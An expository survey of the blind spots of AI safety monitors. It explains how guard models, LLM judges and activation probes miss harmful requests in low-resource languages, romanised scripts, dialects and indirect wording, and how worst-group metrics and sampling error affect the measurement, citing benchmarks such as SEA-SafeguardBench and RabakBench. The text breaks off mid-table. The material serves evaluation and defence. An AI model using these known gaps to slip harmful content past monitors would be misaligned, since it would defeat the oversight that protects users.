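# Blind spots of AI safety monitors on underrepresented inputs

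## Safety monitors and the groups of input they judge

A safety monitor is a system that checks an AI model, called the protected model, for harmful use. It examines the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags whatever looks harmful. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training sometimes fails, so they use monitors to catch the harm it doesn't prevent. Monitors also fail, and more often on some kinds of input than others. A monitor that scores well on an average test can still miss most of the harm in a language, dialect or kind of situation that was rare in its training data.

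A safety monitor may block a question about how to build a bomb when it is asked in English but let the same question through in Lao. *SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) presents a similar case in an illustrative diagram and measures the effect on prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. Llama Guard, a widely used open monitor from Meta, blocked 59% of the unsafe prompts in English and 50% in the multilingual set. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 60% and 29%, respectively. Both monitors missed about 40% of the unsafe English prompts, and OpenAI's service had a much larger drop on the multilingual set.

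### Three kinds of monitor

A guard model is a language model that its developers have trained further on texts labelled safe or unsafe, so that it produces those labels and little else. Shan and Yang built one called SEALGuard. In SEALGuard, software wraps the user's message in a template that describes the task, lists the categories of unsafe content, marks where the conversation begins and ends, and requires an answer starting with "safe" or "unsafe". The model computes a raw value for each of the 152,064 tokens (word pieces) in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns those values into probabilities. The most probable token becomes the first word of the answer, which is the verdict.

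A single word discards a lot of information, so researchers who want a graded score look at the probabilities behind it. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, took theirs from the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens. The simplest version is

score = p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)),

and picking the likelier of the two words then amounts to flagging every score above 0.5. Some commercial services return only coarse grades, such as low, medium and high or a whole number from 0 to 7, which Tasawong and colleagues had to convert into numbers.

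An LLM judge is a general language model that receives a written policy along with a text and decides whether the text breaks the policy. Mozilla.ai, in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, tested such judges on chatbot answers to asylum seekers. One of them, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, returned true or false with its reasons. One rule in the policy was that answers on medical or legal matters must encourage people to consult a professional. An operator can also write rules for harms that no standard category covers. For example, telling a political refugee to contact the embassy of the country they fled could get them arrested, but it looks harmless under a generic policy. However, a judge's verdict can depend on how the policy is written. When Mozilla.ai replaced the English policy with a Farsi one that had the same meaning, GPT-5-nano's verdict on the same answers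 changed in 10% to 21% of cases, depending on which model had produced the answers.

Guards and judges overlap. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static guards, whose categories are fixed at training time, from dynamic guards such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which have safety training but also read whatever policy the operator supplies. Other guards judge actions rather than messages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests guards that read the user's request, the task history and the next tool call an AI agent proposes, and judge the call before it runs.

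An activation probe reads the protected model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces for every token, rather than the text itself. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, trained two probes on 3,000 prompts. One was linear and used only the activations for the last token of the request; the other learned which tokens to give weight to across the whole input. He also rebuilt Latent Guard, a simpler method that compares the activations for a new request with the mean for 100 harmful prompts and the mean for 100 harmless ones. Probes need little extra computation because the protected model has already done most of it, and companies now run them in production. But a probe can only use what the protected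 model has represented. Karne found that softer wording lowered the level of harm represented inside the model even when the intent stayed the same, and the probes' recall fell with it.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Every kind of monitor needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an input. Demirkiran and Ernstberger set theirs at 0.5. To limit false alarms, Karne ran each monitor on 10,000 benign prompts from real conversations, picked the threshold that flagged 1% of them, and kept it for every later test. This choice can change the results substantially. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran the smallest Qwen3Guard model on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. When only "unsafe" counted as a flag,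 the model flagged 40% to 50% of them in ten of the eleven languages. Counting "controversial" as well raised that to 78% to 85%.

The operator decides what happens after a monitor flags a request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, lists the usual options, which are to block the request, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it, often to a person. False alarms cause problems in each case. A service with ten million harmless requests a day and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 100,000 of them, far too many for most review teams, so operators tend to set strict thresholds for flagging.

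The table below uses invented figures to show how a monitor might score 1,000 harmful inputs and 10,000 harmless ones. Of the harmful inputs, 900 are in English and 100 are in a language that was rare in training.

| Score | Harmful, English | Harmful, rare language | Harmless, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 810 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 | 50 | 400 |
| below 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 9,500 |

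With the threshold at 0.8, the monitor flags 840 of the 1,000 harmful inputs and 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful inputs it flags, is 84%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, is 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 95% and the false positive rate to 5%. Many papers instead report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful). F1 is about 0.87 at the 0.8 threshold, but it would change if the test had a different mix of harmful and harmless inputs.

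AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A harmful input in the top band scores higher than the 9,900 harmless inputs below it and ties with the other 100, which gives 0.995. The same calculation gives 0.97 for the middle band and 0.475 for the bottom one. The overall AUROC is the average of these values, weighted by the number of harmful inputs in each band, and comes to about 0.97.

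For the rare language alone, AUROC is still 0.88, but recall at the stricter threshold is only 30%. AUROC can be high when harmful text ranks above most harmless text, but an operator who tolerates only 1% false positives needs it to rank above nearly all harmless text. Karne's results show this gap in a real guard model, WildGuard. On 647 harmful requests, its AUROC was 0.99 when the wording was direct and 0.96 when it was indirect, while its recall fell from 88% to 54%.

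### Subgroups

A subgroup is a set of inputs that share some property. The properties that matter most for monitors are these:

- Language, including the script. Sabadin and colleagues tested a list of offensive words on Hindi in Latin letters. The list held Hindi words in their native script, so it matched nothing and missed every hateful sentence.
- Dialect, such as Jamaican English or African American English.
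- Mention of a social group, for instance sentences that name gay people or Muslims, whatever they go on to say about them.
- Situation, meaning what is going on in the conversation or task. An agent that conceals a failed tool call is in a different situation from a user who asks for a weapon.
- Wording. The same request can name its aim bluntly or leave it implied.

Subgroups overlap. A message in romanised Hindi that hints at violence against Muslims without using a slur or a threat belongs to a language group, an identity group and a wording group. A monitor might do tolerably on Hindi and on hints but still fail on hints in Hindi. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Eleven languages and three levels of directness already make 33 groups, some of which will contain hardly any examples.

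Often nobody has recorded which group an input belongs to. Software can usually identify a message's language, but less reliably when people mix two languages or write one in the script of another. Dialect, situation and wording rarely come with a label, so researchers have to construct one. Karne generated versions of each request at three levels of explicitness, then had two language models and after them two people check that the intent had survived. The two people separated "direct" from "blunt" less consistently than the other levels. Demirkiran and Ernstberger started from 1,220 labelled agent steps and translated only the user's instruction, leaving every tool call and label unchanged, so any change in the guard's verdicts beyond its ordinary noise had to come from the language. Ordinary traffic has no such matched versions, and a monitor can easily fail on a subgroup that its operator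 doesn't know exists.

### Blind spots, over-flagging and failed refusals

A blind spot is a subgroup on which a monitor misses far more harmful inputs than its average suggests. The rare language in the invented table is a blind spot because the monitor misses 70% of the harmful inputs there, compared with 16% overall. There is no agreed cut-off for "far more", and researchers often report worst-group recall, which is the lowest recall among the subgroups. Gaps in real monitors can be just as large. Sabadin and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults) in English and 77.1% in romanised Hindi. Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot rather than to moderate hate speech, which may explain some of its errors but hardly explains the gap between the two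 languages.

People often confuse blind spots with over-flagging, where a monitor flags too much harmless text from a group. Over-flagging silences people and a blind spot leaves them unprotected, and a group can suffer either without the other. The same Qwen3Guard model flagged 19.9% of the harmless look-alike sentences in romanised Hindi, its lowest rate in any of the eleven languages, so anyone who checked only false positives would conclude that it treated romanised Hindi best. A single F1 score doesn't separate the two errors. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on ten African languages, with about as many safe prompts as unsafe ones, and nearly half of the guards reached an F1 of 53.1% or less, close to what guessing would achieve. Splitting the errors showed that the Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guards leaned towards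 over-flagging. The two sets need different fixes, because a lower threshold would help the first catch more harm but make the second over-flag more.

A monitor's failure can also be confused with the protected model's own failure to refuse. Much of the literature on "guardrails" is about refusals and involves no monitor, so its findings do not necessarily apply to monitors. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models on 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. They found that 22 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok, were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training. A company that used results like these to infer which languages its monitor handles poorly could pick the wrong ones.

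Refusal rates can also mislead about the protected model itself. Azime and colleagues describe "incidental non-assistance" in African languages, in which the model fails to give harmful help only because its answer is garbled or incomplete. The model has not recognised the request as harmful, and might well comply if it could write the language better.

The two failures are distinct, but a missed request does damage only if the protected model also answers it. Karne therefore measured recall separately on requests that the protected model answered at least once in eight tries and on those it always refused. With indirect wording, the four text monitors he tested caught the refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as the answered ones. The lowest ratio was for gpt-oss-safeguard, and it worsened to 2.0 when the wording was direct. Overall recall is therefore likely to overstate how much a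 monitor helps, because it counts many requests the model would have refused anyway.

### Why a rare group counts for little in training

Developers usually train guards and probes by average-loss training, also known as empirical risk minimization. The loss on one example is a number that grows as the monitor's score moves away from the correct label, and training adjusts the monitor to make the mean loss over all examples as small as possible. If the examples fall into groups that do not overlap, that mean is

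average loss = (n₁/n) × L₁ + (n₂/n) × L₂ + …,

where n is the total number of examples, n₁ the number in group 1 and L₁ the mean loss in that group. Each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a language supplies 1% of the examples. Cutting its loss from 1.0 to 0.2 could turn a useless monitor into a good one for the people who speak it, yet the average falls by only 0.008. Shaving about 0.008 off the loss on the other 99% achieves just as much, and few users would notice the difference. A large model can often do both, so a small weight does not guarantee a blind spot, and rarity is only one of several causes. But wherever the two improvements compete, the common group wins. A group with no examples has a weight of exactly zero, and the monitor's performance there depends on whatever carries over from other data. The first Llama Guard was in that position for every language but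 one: Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, wrote that all of their fine-tuning data was in English and that they could not guarantee adequate performance in other languages.

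## Measuring how a monitor does on its worst group

Like average loss, overall recall hardly changes when a small group does badly. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests in the common languages, which supply 97% of the harmful traffic, and 40% in a rare language that supplies the other 3%. Its overall recall is

0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 40% ≈ 93.4%.

If the monitor stopped catching anything in the rare language, its overall catch rate would fall only to about 92.2%. But out of 10,000 harmful requests, it already misses 485 in the common languages and 180 in the rare one, so the rare language, with 3% of the traffic, accounts for 27% of the misses.

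### Worst-group recall and worst-group accuracy

Let R_g be the recall in group g, meaning the probability that a harmful input from that group scores above the threshold, and let p_g be the group's share of all harmful inputs. For G groups that don't overlap, researchers sum up the results in four main ways:

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recall | p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + p_G R_G | 93.4% |
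| Average over groups | (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G | 67.5% |
| Worst-group recall | the smallest R_g | 40% |
| Gap between groups | the largest R_g minus the smallest | 55 points |

The average over groups gives the rare language as much weight as the common ones. That helps when there are two groups but not when there are many. If recall is 95% in nineteen groups and 40% in one, the average is still 92%. The gap between groups can also mislead. A monitor with recall of 45% in one group and 40% in the other has a gap of only 5 points, but it misses more than half of what it should flag in both. Worst-group recall avoids both problems. But a monitor that flags every input has a worst-group recall of 100%, so worst-group recall means little without the false positive rate in each group.

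Worst-group accuracy has the same form:

worst-group accuracy = the smallest value, over all groups g, of P(verdict is correct | group g).

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group, which is equivalent to worst-group accuracy. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms alike, so it depends on how much of a group is harmful. A monitor that never flags anything is 95% accurate on a group in which 5% of inputs are harmful. Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting each group into harmful and harmless inputs. Accuracy on the harmful inputs is then recall, accuracy on the harmless inputs is one minus the false positive rate, and the minimum over all these subgroups covers both kinds of error.

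### One threshold for every group

A monitor may have low recall in a group because it can't tell harmful inputs from harmless ones there, or because all its scores are lower there than in other groups. To see why the difference matters, suppose the scores in every group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the operator flags everything above 2.33.

| Group | Mean score, harmless | Mean score, harmful | False positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
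|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 1% | 75% | 98% |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1% | 20% | 86% |
| C | 1 | 4 | 9% | 95% | 98% |

Each rate is the share of a normal distribution that lies above the threshold of 2.33. For example, the mean score of harmful inputs in group A is 0.67 standard deviations above the threshold, so 75% of them score above it. AUROC depends only on d, the distance between the harmless and harmful means. It equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

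Groups A and C have the same d and therefore the same AUROC, yet users in group C get nine times as many false alarms. Raising the threshold to 3.33 for group C alone would give it exactly the same figures as group A. No threshold can do that for group B, which needs a better monitor. Lowering its threshold to 0.83 would catch 75% of its harmful inputs but also flag 20% of the harmless ones.

A shift in scores can also produce a blind spot. If group C's scores were one point lower than group A's instead of one point higher, recall would be 37% and the false positive rate 0.04%, while AUROC would still be 98%. An operator who measured only recall might mistake this for group B's problem and retrain the monitor unnecessarily.

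Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, designed measures that separate these cases without fixing a threshold. "Subgroup AUC" is the AUROC within one group. Two other measures compare the group with everyone else, called the background. The first compares harmful background inputs with harmless inputs from the group, and drops when false alarms are likely in the group. The second compares harmless background inputs with harmful inputs from the group, and drops when misses are likely. With group A as the background, group C scores 98% on subgroup AUC but 92% on the false-alarm measure. Group B scores 86% on both subgroup AUC and the measure for misses.

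A guard model can have false positive rates like group C's. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports results by language group at a single threshold, and every non-English group had a false positive rate well above the English rate. Averaged over the language groups, the smaller model flagged 23.9% of harmless prompts and missed only 1.9% of harmful ones. The larger model flagged 19.2% and missed 2.5%. These rates suggest that scores run high outside English, but they don't show how well each model separates harmful from harmless prompts in each language. Measuring that would take a subgroup AUC.

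A shared threshold tends to suit the largest groups. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, worked out why for image classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. They set one threshold so that the set should contain the right label for 90% of images. In one experiment it did so for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds photographed on land, a group that made up 2.5% of the images used to set the threshold. If a group's share of those images is π, then

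shortfall in the group = (1 − π) × (success rate elsewhere − success rate in the group).

When π is 2.5%, the small group falls short of the 90% target by nearly the whole difference between the two groups' success rates, because it has too few images to move the threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each group, with nothing else changed, closed most of that gap. The same arithmetic applies when an operator picks a threshold to reach a target recall on pooled traffic.

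### Sampling error and the lowest of many figures

The calculations so far treat recall as known, but in practice researchers estimate it from a sample, and samples from rare groups are small. If a monitor catches 32 of 40 harmful inputs, its measured recall is 80%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%. That range comes from the Wilson formula,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

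where p is the measured recall, n the number of harmful inputs and z = 1.96.

Many evaluations use the simpler p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem and works well only for large samples. If the monitor had caught all 40 inputs, this formula would give an interval of zero width, as if recall were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true values. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. They also warn about clustered questions. Forty harmful prompts made from ten scenarios in four wordings each provide less information than forty unrelated prompts, and an interval that ignores the clustering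 will usually be too narrow.

Picking out the worst group makes sampling error a more serious problem. Suppose a researcher tests a monitor on twenty groups with 40 harmful inputs each, and the true recall is 80% in all of them. By chance, the lowest measured recall will be near 68% on average and the highest near 91%, so the researcher would report a gap of more than 20 points even though the monitor does equally well on every group. There is an 84% chance that at least one group comes out at 70% or lower.

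When Octadion and colleagues used separate thresholds for each group, the lowest success rate among their four groups averaged between 86% and 88% in each setting, against a target of 90%. They then simulated a procedure that meets the target in every group on average. The lowest of the four rates averaged 84.2% when the two small groups had 13 examples each for setting their thresholds, and 88.0% when they had 250 each. Most of the apparent shortfall therefore came from taking a minimum, so they also report the average over groups.

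Larger samples make these estimates more reliable. With 400 harmful inputs per group instead of 40, the interval around 80% narrows to between 76% and 84%, and the lowest score among twenty equal groups averages about 76%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points takes about 250 harmful inputs, which can be impractical to collect from real traffic. If one request in a thousand is harmful and 3% of those belong to the group, finding 250 means searching more than eight million requests. Researchers therefore write, translate or generate test prompts, and then have to argue that these resemble what people send.

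Measuring false positive rates also requires large samples. A monitor with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of flagging none of 100 harmless inputs, so a test of that size provides little evidence about whether one group's rate is lower than another's.

A test large enough to compare monitors overall can be far too small to measure how a monitor does on each group. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) sampled about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven English benchmarks and found that about 100 items per benchmark were enough to rank the models reliably. It doesn't report results by group or dialect. If 100 harmful items were split evenly among ten dialects, each dialect would have only ten, and a monitor that caught eight of them would have a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94% for its catch rate on that dialect.

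Statistical tests can correct for the number of groups compared. If a researcher compares each of twenty equal groups with the rest at the usual 5% level, and the comparisons are roughly independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm about the monitor. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which in effect divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, giving a threshold of 0.25% for twenty groups. This protects against chance findings but makes it easier to miss a real blind spot in a small group. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead limits the expected proportion of flagged groups that are false alarms. That seems better for a first search, since rechecking a group unnecessarily does less harm than missing a blind spot. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) covers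 both this kind of search and bounds on the disparities across a collection of groups.

Pooling uses results from other groups to make the estimate for a small group less variable. *SureMap* (2024) notes that a pooled average varies much less than a small group's own average but, unlike that average, is biased. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that its method gives much better estimates than separate averages, even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

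A simple form of pooling moves each group's measured recall part of the way towards the mean. Suppose the mean recall is 80%, true recall varies between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each group has 40 harmful inputs. The best weight on a group's own measured recall is then about 0.38, so a measured 68% becomes about 75%. This is sensible if the groups are alike. But if one group has a true recall of 40%, the same rule would typically report about 65%, making the blind spot look like a mild weakness. It is therefore risky to rely on pooled estimates as the only evidence about a worst group.

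The cleanest remedy is to draw a second sample for the group that came out worst. If the monitor's true recall on that group is 80%, the new sample will give 80% on average, however low the first figure was, because the new inputs weren't used to choose the group. Reusing the first sample doesn't work as well. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) simulated the general problem of estimating an effect in a subgroup chosen from the same data. Without an adjustment for that choice, lower bounds that should have held 95% of the time held only 87% to 92% of the time.

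### Who chooses the groups

A worst-group figure depends on the list of groups, and somebody has to write that list. The best-known example for text classifiers is CivilComments, a collection of about 450,000 comments on online news articles. The identity labels come from Borkan and colleagues. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models on unfamiliar or unevenly represented data, turned the collection into a test of worst-group accuracy. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it was toxic. Crowdworkers also marked which identities a comment mentions, whoever wrote it. Eight identities and two labels give sixteen groups, with these sizes in the test data:

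| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 |
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 |

The label has to be part of the group definition because the share of toxic comments differs between identities. A classifier that flagged nothing would treat every comment the same, yet it would be right on 91% of the comments that mention Christians and 68% of those that mention Black people. When each identity's comments are split by label, its accuracy is 100% on every non-toxic group and zero on every toxic one. Koh and colleagues add that without the split, two identities could have equal accuracy even if the errors were mostly false alarms for one and mostly misses for the other.

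They also considered subgroup AUC but rejected it because it assumes that an operator can set a separate threshold for each identity. Worst-group accuracy uses one threshold for everyone, as most deployed classifiers do. It also counts misses and false alarms equally, which an operator may not want. A classifier that they trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Across five training runs, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy, so a single run is weak evidence that one monitor beats another on its worst group.

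Koh and colleagues combined Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other mentions into "other religions", and several sexual and gender identities into "LGBTQ", so that each identity had at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments. They left out mentions of mental illness because they had too little data, but noted that accuracy seemed higher there than in the other groups. These decisions are reasonable, but merging groups can hide a blind spot. If 50 of the 520 toxic comments about other religions mentioned Hindus, a classifier that caught 20% of those and 80% of the rest would still have a recall of 74% for the merged group.

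The identities also overlap. A comment that asks what Black and LGBTQ people have to do with bicycle licensing belongs to the non-toxic group for both identities, while many comments mention no identity and belong to none of the sixteen groups. Worst-group accuracy still works, since taking a minimum doesn't require separate groups, but a weighted sum would count some comments more than once and leave others out. The overlap also makes the groups' results dependent on each other, so a few chance errors can lower the accuracy of several groups at once.

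Dividing the comments into every combination of eight identities and two labels would remove the overlap but produce 512 groups. Koh and colleagues say there is too little data to estimate accuracy on such combinations. Other datasets have the same problem. The structured-regression paper describes a medical test set of 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and 6 are Hispanic women over 80. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. These limits keep the results readable but leave the smallest combinations unexamined.

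Combinations of attributes can matter. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) studies audits of groups defined by many attributes at once. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests for each pairing of language (English or Hindi) and wording (direct or indirect). A monitor catches all the direct English requests and all the indirect Hindi ones, but only 60% of the indirect English and direct Hindi ones. Its recall is 80% for each language and each type of wording, so a table of single attributes would show no gap.

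### Groups without labels

Most of these calculations require a group label for each input. Liu and colleagues point out that labelling a whole training set by group is expensive, and they use group labels only on a much smaller validation set. Those labels are enough to compute worst-group error, subject to the sampling problems above, but only for groups that someone thought to label.

One substitute that needs no group labels is the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, no group can have a higher average loss than this. The bound is useful in training but nearly useless for reporting recall. In the example at the start of this section, the monitor misses 6.7% of harmful requests. The worst 3% of those requests are therefore all misses, so the lower bound on recall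 for a group of that size is zero.

Software can also predict the group. Octadion and colleagues used a small classifier to do this when they set thresholds for each group. In 30 of 34 comparisons, the worst group's success rate was within two points of the rate with the true groups. One of the other four came from a setting where the group classifier had an AUROC of 0.999, so even a good classifier doesn't guarantee a similar success rate.

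Wrong group labels usually make a blind spot look smaller. If a quarter of the harmful messages that a language identifier classes as Wolof are really French, and the monitor's recall is 40% on Wolof and 95% on French, its measured recall on Wolof will be about 54%. Predicting a person's gender or religion also attaches a sensitive label to someone who never supplied it. Octadion and colleagues would allow such predictions when an operator audits its own system, but not for decisions about individuals.

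Researchers can instead search for groups, for instance by clustering the monitor's errors. Because the search examines many possible groups and keeps those on which the monitor appears to do badly, checking the results on a second sample is even more important than with a fixed list.

### Which groups current benchmarks can measure

Worst-group recall can only be measured over groups that have test data, so a monitor's true worst-group recall is at most the lowest measured figure, apart from sampling error. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 and scored each from 0 to 2 on up to nine aspects of its design. Twenty-seven of the benchmarks concern safety, including tests of monitors and of protected models, and the other ten test general language ability.

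Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks mainly target low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks, so researchers evidently can collect data in these languages. Safety benchmarks still barely cover Central Asia, large parts of sub-Saharan Africa or the Indigenous languages of the Americas.

Dialect is the aspect that the 27 safety benchmarks cover least well. Eighteen make no allowance for dialect or for code-switching, which is mixing languages within a conversation or sentence. Three make such variation central to the test. Two of these, RabakBench and SGToxicGuard, were built for Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, a creole that combines English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. The third, CSRT, mixes languages within a single request to see whether this gets past a model's safety training.

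False positives also get little attention. Five of the 27 benchmarks measure them systematically, including only one of the three dialect benchmarks, CSRT. Without harmless examples in a dialect, a researcher can measure a monitor's recall on that dialect but can't tell whether high recall comes from accurate detection or from flagging nearly everything unfamiliar. Such over-flagging occurred in CSRT's results, where filters that block text to which a language model assigns low probability stopped 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless code-switched ones.

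In the review's table of scores, 19 of the 27 safety benchmarks get full marks for reporting results by language, and the seven that score zero each cover only one language. Missing or thin data is therefore a bigger obstacle to finding a monitor's worst language than a habit of publishing averages. Results can differ widely between languages. Mustafa and Wu cite RabakBench's finding that the guard model WildGuard has an F1 of 78.9% on Singlish and 2.3% on Tamil, both spoken in Singapore.

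A benchmark in a given language may still be too small or too unrepresentative to measure a monitor's performance there well. AfriHate has about 75,000 items across 15 African languages, but fewer than 200 examples of hate speech in some of them, so a measured recall of 80% in those languages would have a margin of error of more than five percentage points. AraSafe collected prompts from native Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt, so its results may be a poor guide to performance on Arabic from elsewhere.

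The review's counts are approximate too. One author scored all 37 benchmarks, and the other rescored 12 of them. Their scores matched in 51% of cases and were within one point in 92%, with agreement on dialect coverage among the lowest. They then sharpened the definitions and revised the scores. Another reader could still change the figure of 18 benchmarks without dialect coverage by a few, but hardly by enough to make such coverage common.

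## Monitors across languages

Most tests of monitors outside English report F1, the measure that combines recall with precision. If a test has H harmful items, and a monitor correctly flags T of them and wrongly flags F harmless ones, then

F1 = 2T / (H + T + F).

The F1 score of a monitor that flags everything depends only on how much of the test is harmful. It is 67% when half of the items are harmful and 87% when 77% are. A fairly high F1 in a language is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can tell harmful text from harmless text in that language. Some researchers use weighted F1, which calculates F1 separately for harmful and harmless items and averages the two scores, weighted by the number of items in each group. On a test that is half harmful, flagging everything then scores only 33%, and random guessing scores about 50%.

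### Misses and false alarms in Southeast Asian languages

The most detailed error rates come from SEA-SafeguardBench, in which Tasawong and colleagues paired every item in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai or Vietnamese with an English version. Its general part has 600 prompts per language, drawn equally from three English benchmarks. Bilingual annotators corrected translations from Google Translate and could make the wording ruder or more natural, so the prompts are closer to real messages than raw machine translations would be.

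The table below gives recall and then the false positive rate for six monitors on these prompts. Recall is calculated from the published F1 scores and false positive rates, which imply that about 350 of the 600 prompts are harmful.

| Monitor | English | Indonesian | Tamil | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79% / 12% | 73% / 12% | 69% / 11% | 57% / 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 70% / 9% | 65% / 10% | 76% / 45% | 65% / 36% |
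| PolyGuard (8B, Ministral version) | 92% / 33% | 89% / 33% | 81% / 31% | 76% / 34% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54% / 5% | 40% / 4% | 12% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 42% / 7% | 31% / 5% | 27% / 6% | 12% / 6% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) as an LLM judge | 97% / 44% | 96% / 54% | 96% / 63% | 97% / 71% |

OpenAI's service has a clear blind spot in Tamil and Burmese. Llama Guard 4 has slightly better recall in Tamil than in English, but it flags nearly half of the harmless Tamil prompts. Its F1 score barely reflects these false positives, falling only from 79% to 73%. Gemma 3, a general language model that Tasawong and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, catches almost all harmful prompts in every language, but it also flags 71% of harmless prompts in Burmese. An operator who looked only at recall would conclude that Gemma 3 had no language gap.

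Tasawong and colleagues' main measure is AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Like AUROC, it needs no fixed threshold, but random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items, here about 58%, rather than the 50% it gives for AUROC. Averaged over all the monitors, AUPRC on the general prompts was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. That average includes some total failures. OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 88.0% in English and 58.3% in Burmese, so its scores for Burmese prompts were no better than random guesses, and lowering the threshold would not help.

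Lowering the threshold can help in other cases. On another part of the benchmark, the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, had an AUPRC of 91.7% on Burmese prompts but an F1 of 15.8%. It ranked the prompts well and raised no false alarms, but flagged only about one in twelve harmful prompts. Tasawong and colleagues found that the F1 of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold near 0.1, far below the usual 0.5.

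### Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil

Another test from the region starts from local speech instead of English benchmarks. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, which has 1,341 items in Singlish and the same items in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some are comments from Singaporean web forums, either as posted or rewritten as chatbot requests. For others, the researchers used a language model to write Singlish prompts that guards would misjudge, and a human reviewer removed those that made no sense or didn't fit local usage.

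Six fluent Singlish speakers labelled only 50 examples. Chua and colleagues picked the three language models that agreed with them most, and a majority vote of those models determined the labels for the whole set. GPT-4o mini then translated the items, guided by sample translations that language professionals had chosen over three rounds. Each translation kept the label of its Singlish original. Language experts rated a sample of the translations on a five-point scale, and those into Chinese and Malay scored within 0.2 points of translations that people had verified.

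The F1 scores of seven of the thirteen monitors in the test show how uneven the results are:

| Monitor | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5% | 0.6% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
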